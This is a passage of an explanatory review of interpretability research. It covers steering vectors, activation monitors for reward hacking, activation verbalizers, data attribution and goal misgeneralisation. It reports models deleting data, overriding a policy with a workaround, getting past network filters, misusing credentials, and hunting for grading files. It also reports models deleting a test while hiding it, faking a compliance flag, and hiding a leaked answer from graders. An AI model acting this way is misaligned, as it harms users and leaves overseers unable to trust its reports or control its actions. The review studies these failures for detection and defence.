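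The results are consistent with the vectors changing how much the model deliberates, which then changes what it does. But the vectors could also affect deliberation and actions separately. Researchers could test this by making the model write out its reasoning in every continuation and checking whether the vectors still change the number of destructive actions.

The last column of the table shows that the vector readings differed before destructive actions even without steering, which makes the steering results more relevant to ordinary behaviour. However, the comparison was with moments just before the model stopped to reason harmlessly, so the two groups differed in whether the model acted as well as in whether it did damage. High "relaxed" and low "cautious" readings may precede actions of any kind, and most actions in a coding session are harmless. Comparing destructive actions with harmless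 ones would better test whether these readings could warn of destructive actions.

Anthropic's account of these experiments doesn't mention control vectors like the ones about trains. It reports the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting each vector, which helps because damage that occurs equally in both directions cancels out. Testing many vectors and picking out the groups that worked makes chance findings more likely, although several emotions of the same kind would be unlikely to agree by chance.

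### A feature that both suggests and discourages

The researchers then steered with the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the earlier session where the model had searched for credentials. The search became less common both when they amplified the feature and when they suppressed it, although one might expect amplifying it to make the model behave less safely, or suppressing it to remove a warning.

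When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider searching for credentials and tried to do the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model more often stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate amplification made the unwanted action more common, and that refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

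Anthropic concludes that the feature represents the content of the unsafe act, so a small amount of it makes the act more salient to the model, but that it also has a negative connotation, so a large amount triggers a refusal. A robot's concept of a vase represents something to protect, so erasing it can only make the robot less careful. But a coding agent's concept of unsafe code also represents things the agent might do, and erasing it may keep the agent from coming up with them.

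To test for the negative connotation, the researchers compared the feature's direction with their emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Each therefore accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The consistency of the ten is more impressive, though vectors for hatred, disgust and rage presumably resemble one another, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

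The finding also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' experiments on open-weight models, in which pushing activations towards the judgement "unsafe" hardly affected which action the model chose. The two studies used different models and vectors, and their steering strengths may not be comparable. Anthropic's detailed result comes from one transcript, so it is too early to say which pattern is typical.

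The experiment does show that the model was using the concept the feature encoded, because the feature was active without steering and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour. But the model used the concept partly to come up with the harmful plan.

### What training contributed

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further to act as an assistant. To find out when the misbehaviour arose, Anthropic took transcripts in which the assistant had misbehaved, cut them just before the misbehaviour, and had both the original text predictor and the final assistant continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness (taking more initiative than the user wanted) increased most with the further training, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly.

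The text predictor therefore already had the destructive tendency, at least when it continued these transcripts. Anthropic warns that the transcripts may contain subtle signs of misbehaviour before the cut, and a text predictor will tend to continue that behaviour. Selecting transcripts from assistants that had misbehaved creates the opposite bias, because it picks situations where assistants do badly. This may exaggerate the increases in cheating and overeagerness. Destructive actions fell despite that bias.

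The researchers had much less success explaining the changes with features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activity didn't always mean the same thing. They found no clear correlation between how strongly a feature affected behaviour and how much its activity changed. Persona vectors for rigour increased, which fits with training that teaches a model to deliberate, but overeagerness increased as well.

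A much simpler method worked better in some cases. The researchers searched the training data for key phrases or commands from the unwanted behaviour and found data that had specifically reinforced it. They concluded that at least some effects of training are easier to understand as the result of rewarding very similar behaviour than as the work of a general internal mechanism.

Finding a matching command in the training data doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour, since the model might have learned the behaviour from other examples. Retraining without the matching examples would be a proper test, but an expensive one. Still, the search gives a developer something to fix, whereas knowing that the unsafe feature was active doesn't.

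*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later model's system card, reports a similar case. Some of the model's computer-use training tasks had rewarded guessing credentials, and the habit generalised. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks, found that around half encouraged or allowed some form of hacking, and removed those until it could improve them. Older models had been unable to find the loopholes, and the company hadn't checked again with newer ones.

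### Destructive actions in later models

Destructive actions haven't become steadily rarer across Anthropic's later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In June, however, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, and more likely than Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, for instance changing a shared database where an earlier model might have changed only local code.

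The June comparison used a better version of the rewinding test. Each model continued the cut transcripts for up to eight actions. Another Claude model simulated most of the computer's responses, and a judge scored the sequence of actions without seeing the model's reasoning or commentary. The researchers had noticed that a model looks worse when it continues its own transcripts, because it had already failed in those situations. They therefore tested every model on sets of transcripts from several models and averaged the results. The Mythos Preview steering study doesn't describe such a correction, but the bias matters less there because the study compares the same model with and without a vector.

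Anthropic flagged the behaviour in 1% to 2% of sessions and describes it as rare. The behaviour still matters at that rate because one session can do a lot of damage, as the PocketOS deletion shows.

The June card doesn't repeat the steering experiments on destructive actions. Its white-box evidence comes mainly from a Claude-based investigator that used an activation verbalizer on transcripts other monitors had flagged. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. In one case, the system prompt forbade direct internet access. In its visible reasoning, the model described its next step as checking whether the network was reachable, but the verbalizer's output described a deliberate attempt to get past the filter.

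Sometimes the transcript showed that the model represented the problem. In another test, Mythos 5 found a colleague's credential, wrote that using it was "ethically questionable", and then used it to submit work under the colleague's name. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, saw the same model, under its public name Fable 5, describe price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead with it. White-box methods are more useful where the text doesn't show that the model represents the problem, or where a researcher wants to change the representation and observe the effect.

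Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists, among the most common findings of a similar investigation, the model's awareness of destructive or out-of-scope actions and its internal representation of user consent that nobody had given. In one example, a policy stopped the model from deleting rows from a production table. The model wrote that it could use a workaround or leave the deletion to the user, then used the workaround. Just before it did, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model believed the user had already approved, but the transcript contained no such approval.

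These activations came from an early snapshot of Opus 5, and the investigator was told to look for differences between the model's internal representations and its stated reasoning. The findings are therefore examples from a biased search and don't show what share of destructive actions involve imagined consent. The review of Fable 5.1 reports related behaviour found without white-box methods, in which the model overstated what a user had authorised in fewer than 0.01% of cases.

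All of this white-box evidence comes from one company studying its own models, often with other versions of Claude as investigators and judges. Outside researchers can check some of the behaviour but not the white-box readings, because they don't have access to the models' activations.

### When the concept doesn't restrain the model

In these cases, training the model to recognise danger would have added little, because the model already had some representation of it. It is more useful to ask why that representation didn't restrain the model. The studies suggest several reasons, each calling for a different remedy.

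The model may weigh the risk and decide that finishing the task matters more. Anthropic speculates that this happened in the credential search. In that case the model resembles the indifferent robot, and a developer would need to change the rewards, starting with any training tasks that reward reckless behaviour.

Alternatively, the model may act before the concept has much influence, like the habitual robot. The steering results support this for at least some sessions, since more deliberation went with less damage. A developer could require written reasoning before any action that is hard to reverse. But reasoning isn't always enough, since Mythos 5 called using the colleague's credential questionable in its reasoning and carried on.

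More hesitation would probably prevent some harm but also leave some useful tasks unfinished. One of the Opus 5 tests asked models to diagnose a failing job, and the right decision was always to leave a healthy machine alone. Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 on this test, which Anthropic attributes to greater reluctance to act, since Opus 4.7 was no more thorough. Because doing nothing is always correct, a test like this can't measure the drawbacks of reluctance. A developer steering a model towards caution would therefore also have to measure how many useful tasks it stops finishing, not just how many database deletions it avoids.

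The model may also recognise the danger but believe it has permission. If the reading of Opus 5 is right, a stronger concept of harm might not help, because people routinely delete production data with approval. The fault would be in the model's belief about what the user had said. Researchers could test this by adding a clear statement to the transcript that the user hasn't approved the deletion, then rerunning the model from that point. If the deletions stopped, a mistaken belief in consent would be a good explanation. If they continued, the imagined approval was more likely a rationalisation.

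Finally, the representation may be too vague. A model could represent "unsafe and risky code" without representing the much more specific concept "this volume holds a company's only copy of its bookings", and so treat a catastrophic deletion as an ordinary risk. The missing-concept account would then be partly right, and a probe for the specific consequence would be more informative than a general danger feature.

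A developer can take precautions without knowing which explanation is right. Anthropic found that system prompts could reduce overeager behaviour in Mythos 5 when it operated a computer. A deletion tool that requires the user's confirmation would protect the data in any case, as long as the model can't confirm the deletion itself.

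## Detecting reward hacking from activations

A successful reward hack can look just like a finished task, which makes it harder to notice than a deleted database. For example, a coding agent can write a program that returns an object that counts as equal to everything. The program then passes every test that compares its output with the correct answer, and a developer who sees only the test results has no reason to check the code.

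The agent's activations may still reveal the hack. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its system prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model always chose an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always chose an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reply was just a number, so the formula must have influenced it through the activations.

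A model that knowingly cheats on a coding task has to represent what the tests check and a way to pass them without solving the problem. It may also represent that the user would object. An honest model probably needs less of this information. A monitor could look for any of these representations in the model's activations.

A model that has learned a proxy may have no signal for cheating in its activations. Suppose a reward model favours long answers, a flaw that feature attribution can sometimes suggest. Training on its scores makes long answers more common, and the trained model may write them without representing the reward model or any difference between a long answer and a good one. A probe for cheating would then have nothing to detect. A probe could still identify long answers, though a word count would also do this.

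Habits learned from a flawed training task are harder to classify. If Gui is right that coding agents learned in leaky training environments to look for an existing fix, an agent might represent its search as cheating or as an ordinary first step in debugging, and it would run the same commands in either case.

### Building a monitor

To build an activation monitor, a researcher records the model's activations on examples of reward hacking and of honest work on similar tasks. The honest examples should include some in which the model considers a hack and rejects it. Otherwise the monitor may learn to respond to any mention of cheating.

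Next, the researcher fits a detector, such as a linear probe, and uses it to score every token. A token's score is close to 1 when its activations resemble those from the hacking examples.

The monitor then has to combine thousands of token scores into one decision. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens. Thirty of them concern a hack and score 0.9, and the rest score 0.05. The average is about 0.08, so a monitor that flags averages above 0.5 misses the hack. A monitor that flags any transcript with at least 20 tokens above 0.7 catches it. Using the highest score also catches it, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm. If 1 in 10,000 tokens in honest transcripts scored above the threshold, and these errors were independent, the monitor would flag about 10% of honest 1,000-token transcripts.

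Researchers set a probe's threshold using examples kept out of training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) chose a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on such examples. At that rate, 10,000 honest transcripts would produce 500 false alarms. The real number could be quite different, because the study trained its main probe on datasets from outside the tasks it monitored.

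Finally, a reviewer discards alarms raised when the model was only reading about cheating and checks the rest for real hacks. Training a model against a detector can weaken the detector, because the model may learn to hack without triggering it.

### Models fine-tuned to cheat

In March 2026, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao tested a monitor on three small open models (*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*). They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the scoring method. They trained SAEs on activations from the last four layers, compressed the features, and trained a linear classifier at each layer to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averaged the classifiers' reward-hacking probabilities over all tokens and all four layers, and flagged an answer if the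 average was at least 0.5.

They then fine-tuned new versions on mixtures of the two datasets and compared the monitor's decisions with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that judged the written answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and hit rate into a number between 0 and 1:

| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
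| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These high scores are hard to interpret. If GPT-4o judged 82% of a model's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would get an F1 score of 0.90. To know how much the monitor contributed, we would need its false-alarm rate on honest answers from the same model.

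The classifiers may have learned to recognise the style of answers in School of Reward Hacks rather than cheating, because Wilhelm and colleagues labelled activations by which version of the model produced them, not by whether the answer contained a hack. Every word from the hacking version therefore counted as an example of hacking. The monitor's reported average score generally rose with the share of hacking data, but a style detector's score would probably rise too.

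They conclude that activations can often reveal reward hacking when the output looks harmless. The comparison with GPT-4o can't establish this, because GPT-4o had access only to the output. If the monitor detected a hack that the answer concealed, that detection would have counted as a mistake.

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, Llama's hacking scores were highest early in the reasoning and Qwen's were highest near the end, so a monitor that read only the first few hundred tokens might work on Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

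### A monitor prepared before training

A developer who waits for a model to cheat before building a monitor may miss the first hacks, and training may already have reinforced them. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tests whether a monitor built on an earlier version of a model still works after training has made hacking common.

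The earlier version was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and the later one was the same model after 360 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. The training environment had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares equal to everything, exit before the tests ran, or alter the test report. The instructions described all three and told the model not to use them. The earlier version hacked 5 of 1,995 problems, while a pattern search flagged 970 of the later version's answers.

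For training examples, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write 1,035 pieces of reasoning with answers. It used an exploit in 534 of them, considered and rejected one in 247, and solved the problem without discussing exploits in 254. They ran these texts through the earlier version to record its activations on examples of hacking without waiting for it to hack.

Unlike a linear probe, their monitor uses the activations from all the tokens so far, not just the current one. A small network compresses these activations into 128 numbers. The researchers trained it so that the numbers help predict their own next values and one of them tracks whether the text is carrying out a hack. They then froze the monitor and applied it to 553 answers from the later version.

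The monitor achieved an AUROC of 0.995 on individual tokens. When an alarm required at least 20 tokens to score above 0.7, the monitor caught every hacked answer and raised 14 false alarms. It also outperformed a linear probe trained on the same texts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the alarm rule exploratory, so its measured error rates may be slightly too low.

Some of the false alarms seem reasonable. In ten of the 14, a language model that labelled the reasoning had also marked passages as being about hacking. One answer included a plan to use the always-equal object but ended before the program. It counted as honest because the official label depended only on the final program.

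Even this monitor would work poorly when hacks are rare. About half of the later version's answers were hacks. If about half of the 553 test answers were hacks too, the monitor falsely flagged about 5% of the answers that weren't. With that false-alarm rate and the earlier version's hacking rate of 0.25%, only about 5% of alarms would be correct. The real share would probably be higher, because the earlier version presumably discussed exploits less often and so would cause fewer false alarms.

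The researchers also used the monitor to steer the model, adjusting the activations to lower the score whenever it rose above 0.5. Hacking fell from 24 of 64 problems to none. The model still solved all 12 problems it had solved honestly before, plus two more, though it left more problems unanswered. These results suggest that the monitor's score is connected to something the model uses when it hacks.

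The test was easy in one respect, because the hacks were visible in the text. The pattern search found them in the final programs, and the language model marked the reasoning that led to them. The monitor was also trained on examples of the same three exploits it was tested on. The study shows that a monitor can keep working after substantial further training, but not that it can catch hacks that leave no trace in the text or kinds it wasn't trained on.

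### Screening the training of Mythos Preview

Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview for unfamiliar hacks, which are harder to detect than known ones. An automated system used contrasting pairs of texts to pick out SAE features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception and unsafe behaviour. The researchers added features they had noticed while reading transcripts. They regularly sampled transcripts from training, took each feature's highest activation in each transcript, and flagged those in the top 1% relative to a reference set.

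Claude models grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where a feature was active for a benign reason, such as a character in a story planning a crime. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. This filtering is important because monitoring more features flags more transcripts. With 20 independent features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would be in the top 1% for at least one feature.

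In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature became active while the model searched the file system for anything related to how its work would be scored, eventually finding files containing the grading criteria. In another, the model had to do a task in a web browser and decided its tools weren't sufficient. It opened the computer's application finder and used it to run shell commands, while features for "security bypass" and snooping were active.

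Anthropic presents these as a few examples out of many, and as evidence that white-box monitoring can be useful during training. They show that the system found real problems, but not how many it missed or how many a search for commands containing words like "grading" would have found. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that the monitoring revealed, but never used the features' activations as a training signal.

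In the same report, activation of a desperation concept rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task in testing, then dropped when the model hacked the test. The rise might help a monitor predict a hack, although repeated failures are also easy to see in a transcript.

In the session where a database search accidentally revealed a forbidden answer, a number the model was supposed to estimate, the signal changed as the accident turned into cheating. Features for cheating and for having privileged information appeared along with the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious.

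Features for avoiding suspicion were active as the model did this. The activation verbalizer's output included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". But a person reading the transcript could have caught this too, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The white-box evidence was most useful for interpreting the search itself, where it supported the view that the leak was an accident. Anthropic saw cover-ups of this kind only in a few transcripts from early versions of the model.

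### How an activation verbalizer learns

The way the verbalizer learns to write its sentences gives some reasons to be cautious about treating them as the model's private thoughts, even though they are easy to read.

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models trained together. The verbalizer turns a list of activations *h* into a text *z*. The reconstructor receives only *z* and tries to recover *h*. Training reduces the average of

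‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. An SAE also rebuilds activations from a simpler description, but here the description is a few short paragraphs and not a list of active features.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since each text comes with the activations to reconstruct. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activations, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

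This objective doesn't require *z* to be true or even readable. If both models start as unmodified copies of the model under study, the verbalizer produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They prompt Opus to read a text and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text ends. After this stage, the reconstructions account for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60% to 80%.

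The early summaries may introduce bias, as the researchers acknowledge. They teach the verbalizer to write what Opus imagines a model would be thinking. Later training rewards it for information that helps reconstruction, but inventing something plausible may barely reduce that reward. The missing 20% to 40% of the variation could also include what an auditor is looking for.

The verbalizer confabulates. On a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the verbalizer's claims against the original texts. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual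 claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

These checks cover only claims about the text the model had read. Nobody can look up what the model was thinking, so the error rate for claims about its thoughts is unknown. Repetition across tokens isn't a complete safeguard either, because a verbalizer that tends to assume a certain kind of transcript comes from a test may make the same mistake at every token.

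An intervention on the odd-number task provides better evidence. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers edited these descriptions to mention a penalty instead, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single token of the prompt made the model choose odd numbers much more often, and worked better than adding a random vector. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so the verbalizer had probably identified something the model was using. The effect is fragile, though, because the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

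### Unwritten thoughts about a grader

Anthropic used a verbalizer on two training transcripts where Mythos Preview seemed to be reasoning about a grader without writing about one. In the first, the task prohibited macros, Python and scripts, but the model used macros anyway. At the top of its script, it set a variable called No_macro_used to True and never used it.

At those tokens, the verbalizer described the variable as a "compliance marker" for potential checkers and a trick to hide what the code was doing. Elsewhere, it described the model as reasoning about what the grader probably checked, although the model's own text never mentioned grading.

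In the second transcript, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a test that had been passing, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that the five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion. Just after the deletion, the verbalizer's output included "grading will check this" and a worry about a penalty for deleting tests. References to a grader appeared at roughly 10% of the tokens.

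The SAE only partly supported the verbalizer's output. A feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, and others suggested that the model represented the action as possibly harmful, but no feature indicated thoughts about a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer because its references to a grader recurred so often, and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

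That may be right, but the verbalizer could also have inferred the grader on its own. It started as a copy of an earlier version of the same model, so it has the knowledge to guess why someone would write "No_macro_used=True", as a human reader would. In the deletion case, the system prompt told the model that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass, so some representation of grading is to be expected. The more important question is whether that representation influenced the decision to delete the file, which Anthropic didn't test. One way to test this would be to steer from "reward" to "penalty", as in the odd-number task.

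Someone could also have caught both hacks more simply, by searching the script for macros or comparing the test files before and after the repair. The verbalizer added a possible motive. A developer who thinks the model misunderstood the instructions might rewrite them, whereas one who thinks it was trying to fool a grader should fix the grader and look for other tasks with the same weakness.

### Compared with reading the written reasoning

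Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and another language model can read that reasoning to look for hacks. This method doesn't require labelled examples or access to activations, and it produces evidence that a person can check, so an activation monitor needs to offer some advantage over it.

Activations might reveal reward hacking when the written reasoning is incomplete. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025) reported that reasoning models don't always put their actual reasoning into words, and concluded that monitoring written reasoning may not be enough to catch safety problems reliably. In October 2025, however, Anthropic reported that researchers had tried to train models to reason about malicious tasks without being detected, and that monitoring the reasoning and outputs together prevented this. That result applied to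 the models of the time, and newer models may be better at evading detection.

The 2026 evidence is mixed too. In both the odd-number task and the macro variable case, white-box methods found signs of a reward or grader that the text didn't mention. But in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from tools that read activations. They collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested explanations for it by editing the prompts. Agents with the tools predicted the results of these edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

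The experiment is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence, and it suggests that a transcript often contains most of what a verbalizer would reveal. However, it wasn't specifically about reward hacking, and a tool might help detect silent cheating even if it doesn't help with unexpected behaviour in general.

The study of GPT-OSS-20B doesn't settle the question because the model's hacks were readable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu note that a text-based detector could serve as the monitor if it were reliable and needed little compute. In their environment, a simple pattern search came close to meeting that standard. An activation monitor's advantage there would be early warning, since on average the activations began to resemble those of hacking before the first passage labelled as hacking.

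A probe or an SAE adds relatively little computation because the model has already produced the activations it uses. A verbalizer generates around 500 tokens for each token it examines, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens in full. It therefore makes sense to run probes and a text monitor on everything, and use the verbalizer only on short passages that one of them has flagged.

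None of these studies measured how many hacks an activation monitor catches when the text doesn't reveal them. To measure this, researchers need hacks they can confirm without reading the model's reasoning. In the odd-number task, they can remove the reward formula to see whether it caused the answer. They could do the same with coding tasks by giving the model each task with and without a loophole. They could then test the monitors on cases where the loophole changed the program but the text didn't mention it.

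### From a hack to the task that taught it

Once a developer has confirmed a hack, training-data attribution may help to find where the model learned it. Suppose *f* measures how likely the model is to delete a failing test. A training example with loss *L* changes the model's weights by about −η∇*L*, where η is the step size and ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. This changes *f* by about

−η ∇*f* · ∇*L*.

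If ∇*f* is (2, −1), ∇*L* is (−3, 0) and η is 0.01, then *f* rises by about 0.06, so the example made the deletion more likely. Influence functions, a more elaborate method, estimate how the finished model would differ if an example had carried more or less weight in training. In reinforcement learning, the examples are the model's own attempts, and a cheating attempt with a high reward makes similar cheating more likely.

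Usually, *f* is the probability of a particular response to a particular prompt, which is too narrow for a hack that can take many forms. *Concept Influence* (2026) instead bases *f* on a concept inside the model, such as a probe direction or an SAE feature. A developer could use the probe that detected the hack to find the training examples that most increased its reading. *Concept Influence* also found that simpler methods, including searching for the examples that most activate a probe, approximate this calculation and run more than 20 times faster.

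The interpretability company Goodfire reports a success with this sort of method in *Probe Based Data Attribution*. While being trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the open model OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with certain harmful requests that it used to refuse. Goodfire removed the examples that its probe identified and retrained the model, which reduced the behaviour by 63%. The method did better than gradient-based attribution and language-model judges and, once the probe existed, cost a tenth as much.

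Other results are much less encouraging. Rosser and Lee, in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, tried to remove traits such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used probes, gradients and language-model judges to choose which training examples to filter out. For most traits, none of these methods did better than removing examples at random.

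The difference may depend on how the training data taught the behaviour. According to *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda), simple methods can work well when the behaviour is obvious in the training documents, but attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. A preference for long answers is probably hard to attribute in this way, since thousands of examples may each contribute a little. A training task that lets the model pass by deleting a test is closer to the obvious case, because the deletion appears as a command in the transcript.

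This may be why Anthropic could trace some of Mythos Preview's behaviour with a simple text search of its training data. Monitoring the training transcripts shortens the search further, because each alarm comes from a known task. For instance, when the model emptied files that it couldn't delete, the transcript led directly to a task that was missing its deletion tool.

A verbalizer can also suggest what to look for in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's output indicated that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

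A developer could confirm that a suspicious task caused the model to learn the hack only through an expensive retraining run. But a flawed task needs fixing anyway, so the developer doesn't have to wait for proof.

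## Goals and behaviour that change in new situations

Ordinary tests may not detect goal misgeneralisation, because an agent with the wrong goal can do exactly what its designers want until the situation changes. By contrast, when an agent deletes a failing test, the missing file is evidence of what it did.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels. It earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which is always at the far end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents often ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

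On the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" lead to the same moves and the same reward. Testing on a million new levels wouldn't distinguish the two goals either if the coin were always at the end. More generally, Shah and colleagues describe how two versions of a network can both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which version a developer gets depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as its random starting weights.

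An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contains the information needed to rule it out. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster hit it. It could also collect shields, which destroyed monsters. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though shields had never earned it a point. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, didn't have this problem.

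Varying the training situations therefore helps, but a developer has to guess which variations matter. Interpretability would be very useful if it could reveal the learned goal before anyone thought of moving the coin.

### Inside game-playing agents

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used attribution to trace a CoinRun-trained agent's choice of move, and its estimate of future reward, to objects that a hidden layer detected, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. This explained some of the agent's failures, including one in which an obstacle had been temporarily hidden from view.

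The researchers then edited the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to certain hazards. The edited agents failed more often because of those hazards and otherwise behaved much as before. This is good evidence that the researchers had correctly identified how the agent detected hazards.

It is much harder to use attribution to find out whether the agent is pursuing the coin. A coin on the screen could raise the agent's estimate of future reward because the agent is pursuing the coin, or because it is pursuing the end of the level and using the coin as a landmark. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to show the agent a coin that isn't at the end of the level, and then it would be easier to watch where the agent goes.

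Hilton and colleagues also proposed that networks learn interpretable features when their training environments are diverse enough. Their evidence was that agents trained on more levels generalised better and had features that were easier to interpret. If they are right, interpretability methods would have more difficulty detecting goal misgeneralisation, because the agents most likely to have learned the wrong goal from narrow training would also be the hardest to interpret.

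In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to guide an agent to cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the cheese's position. By changing activations in these channels, they could partially control where the agent went.

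This suggests that an agent may not learn a single goal, since this one pursued different goals in different mazes. Finding the intended goal represented inside a network also doesn't show that the network will pursue it, because this network represented the cheese and still went to the corner in some mazes. A preference for the corner may not need a representation that changes with the input, since the corner never moves and the weights could simply make moves up and right more likely.

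Later work found plans as well as goals. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They used linear probes to read from the agent's activations which way it planned to move and push boxes across particular squares. The plans improved when the agent had extra time to compute before moving, and the researchers could change its behaviour by editing the plans.

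A similar probe on the coin agent might reveal a route that bypasses the coin before the agent takes a step, which would be useful if the first mistake were serious. But on a normal level, the planned route leads to both the coin and the end, so the probe would reveal the problem only on an unusual level. In the maze study, too, the researchers already knew that the agent misbehaved when they started looking for the cause. None of this work predicted a misgeneralised goal from training situations alone.

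### Measuring how unfamiliar a situation is

If a developer can't tell which goal an agent has learned, the next best thing may be a warning that the agent has entered a situation unlike its training. An anomaly detector can provide one without any examples of failure. The developer records activations on the training data and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The distance of new activations *h* from the training data is then

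*D*(*h*) = √[(*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)]

This is called the Mahalanobis distance. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) applied it to the activations of image classifiers, using a separate mean for each class.

Suppose one of the coin agent's activations tracks whether a coin is in view and another tracks whether the end wall is in view. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the coin is next to the wall in training. When the coin and the wall are both visible, the activations are (1, 1) and *D* is about 1.0. When the coin appears without the wall, the activations are (1, −1). Their ordinary distance from the mean is the same, but *D* is about 4.5 because this combination is rare in training.

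The detector would therefore flag the moved coin, the situation in which the two goals lead to different behaviour. But it would flag it just as strongly for an agent that went on to collect the coin, because *D* measures how unusual the activations are, not whether the agent will handle the situation badly. A level with an unfamiliar background might score even higher and cause no problems.

A low score doesn't prove the agent is safe either. If the agent had never learned to represent the coin, moving it wouldn't change the activations much, and the detector would miss the change. The "anti-expert" that misled the sphere-visiting agent may also have looked familiar, since it visited the same spheres as the expert, only in a different order.

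For 1,000 activations, the covariance matrix Σ has about 500,000 distinct entries to estimate. With too little data, Σ⁻¹ can greatly exaggerate small differences in directions that hardly varied during training. False alarms also add up quickly when an agent makes thousands of decisions a day.

A developer can still use flagged cases to decide what to add to the training data. For example, someone who saw a batch of flagged cases in which a coin appeared without a wall might think of moving the coin, and could then see what the agent does.

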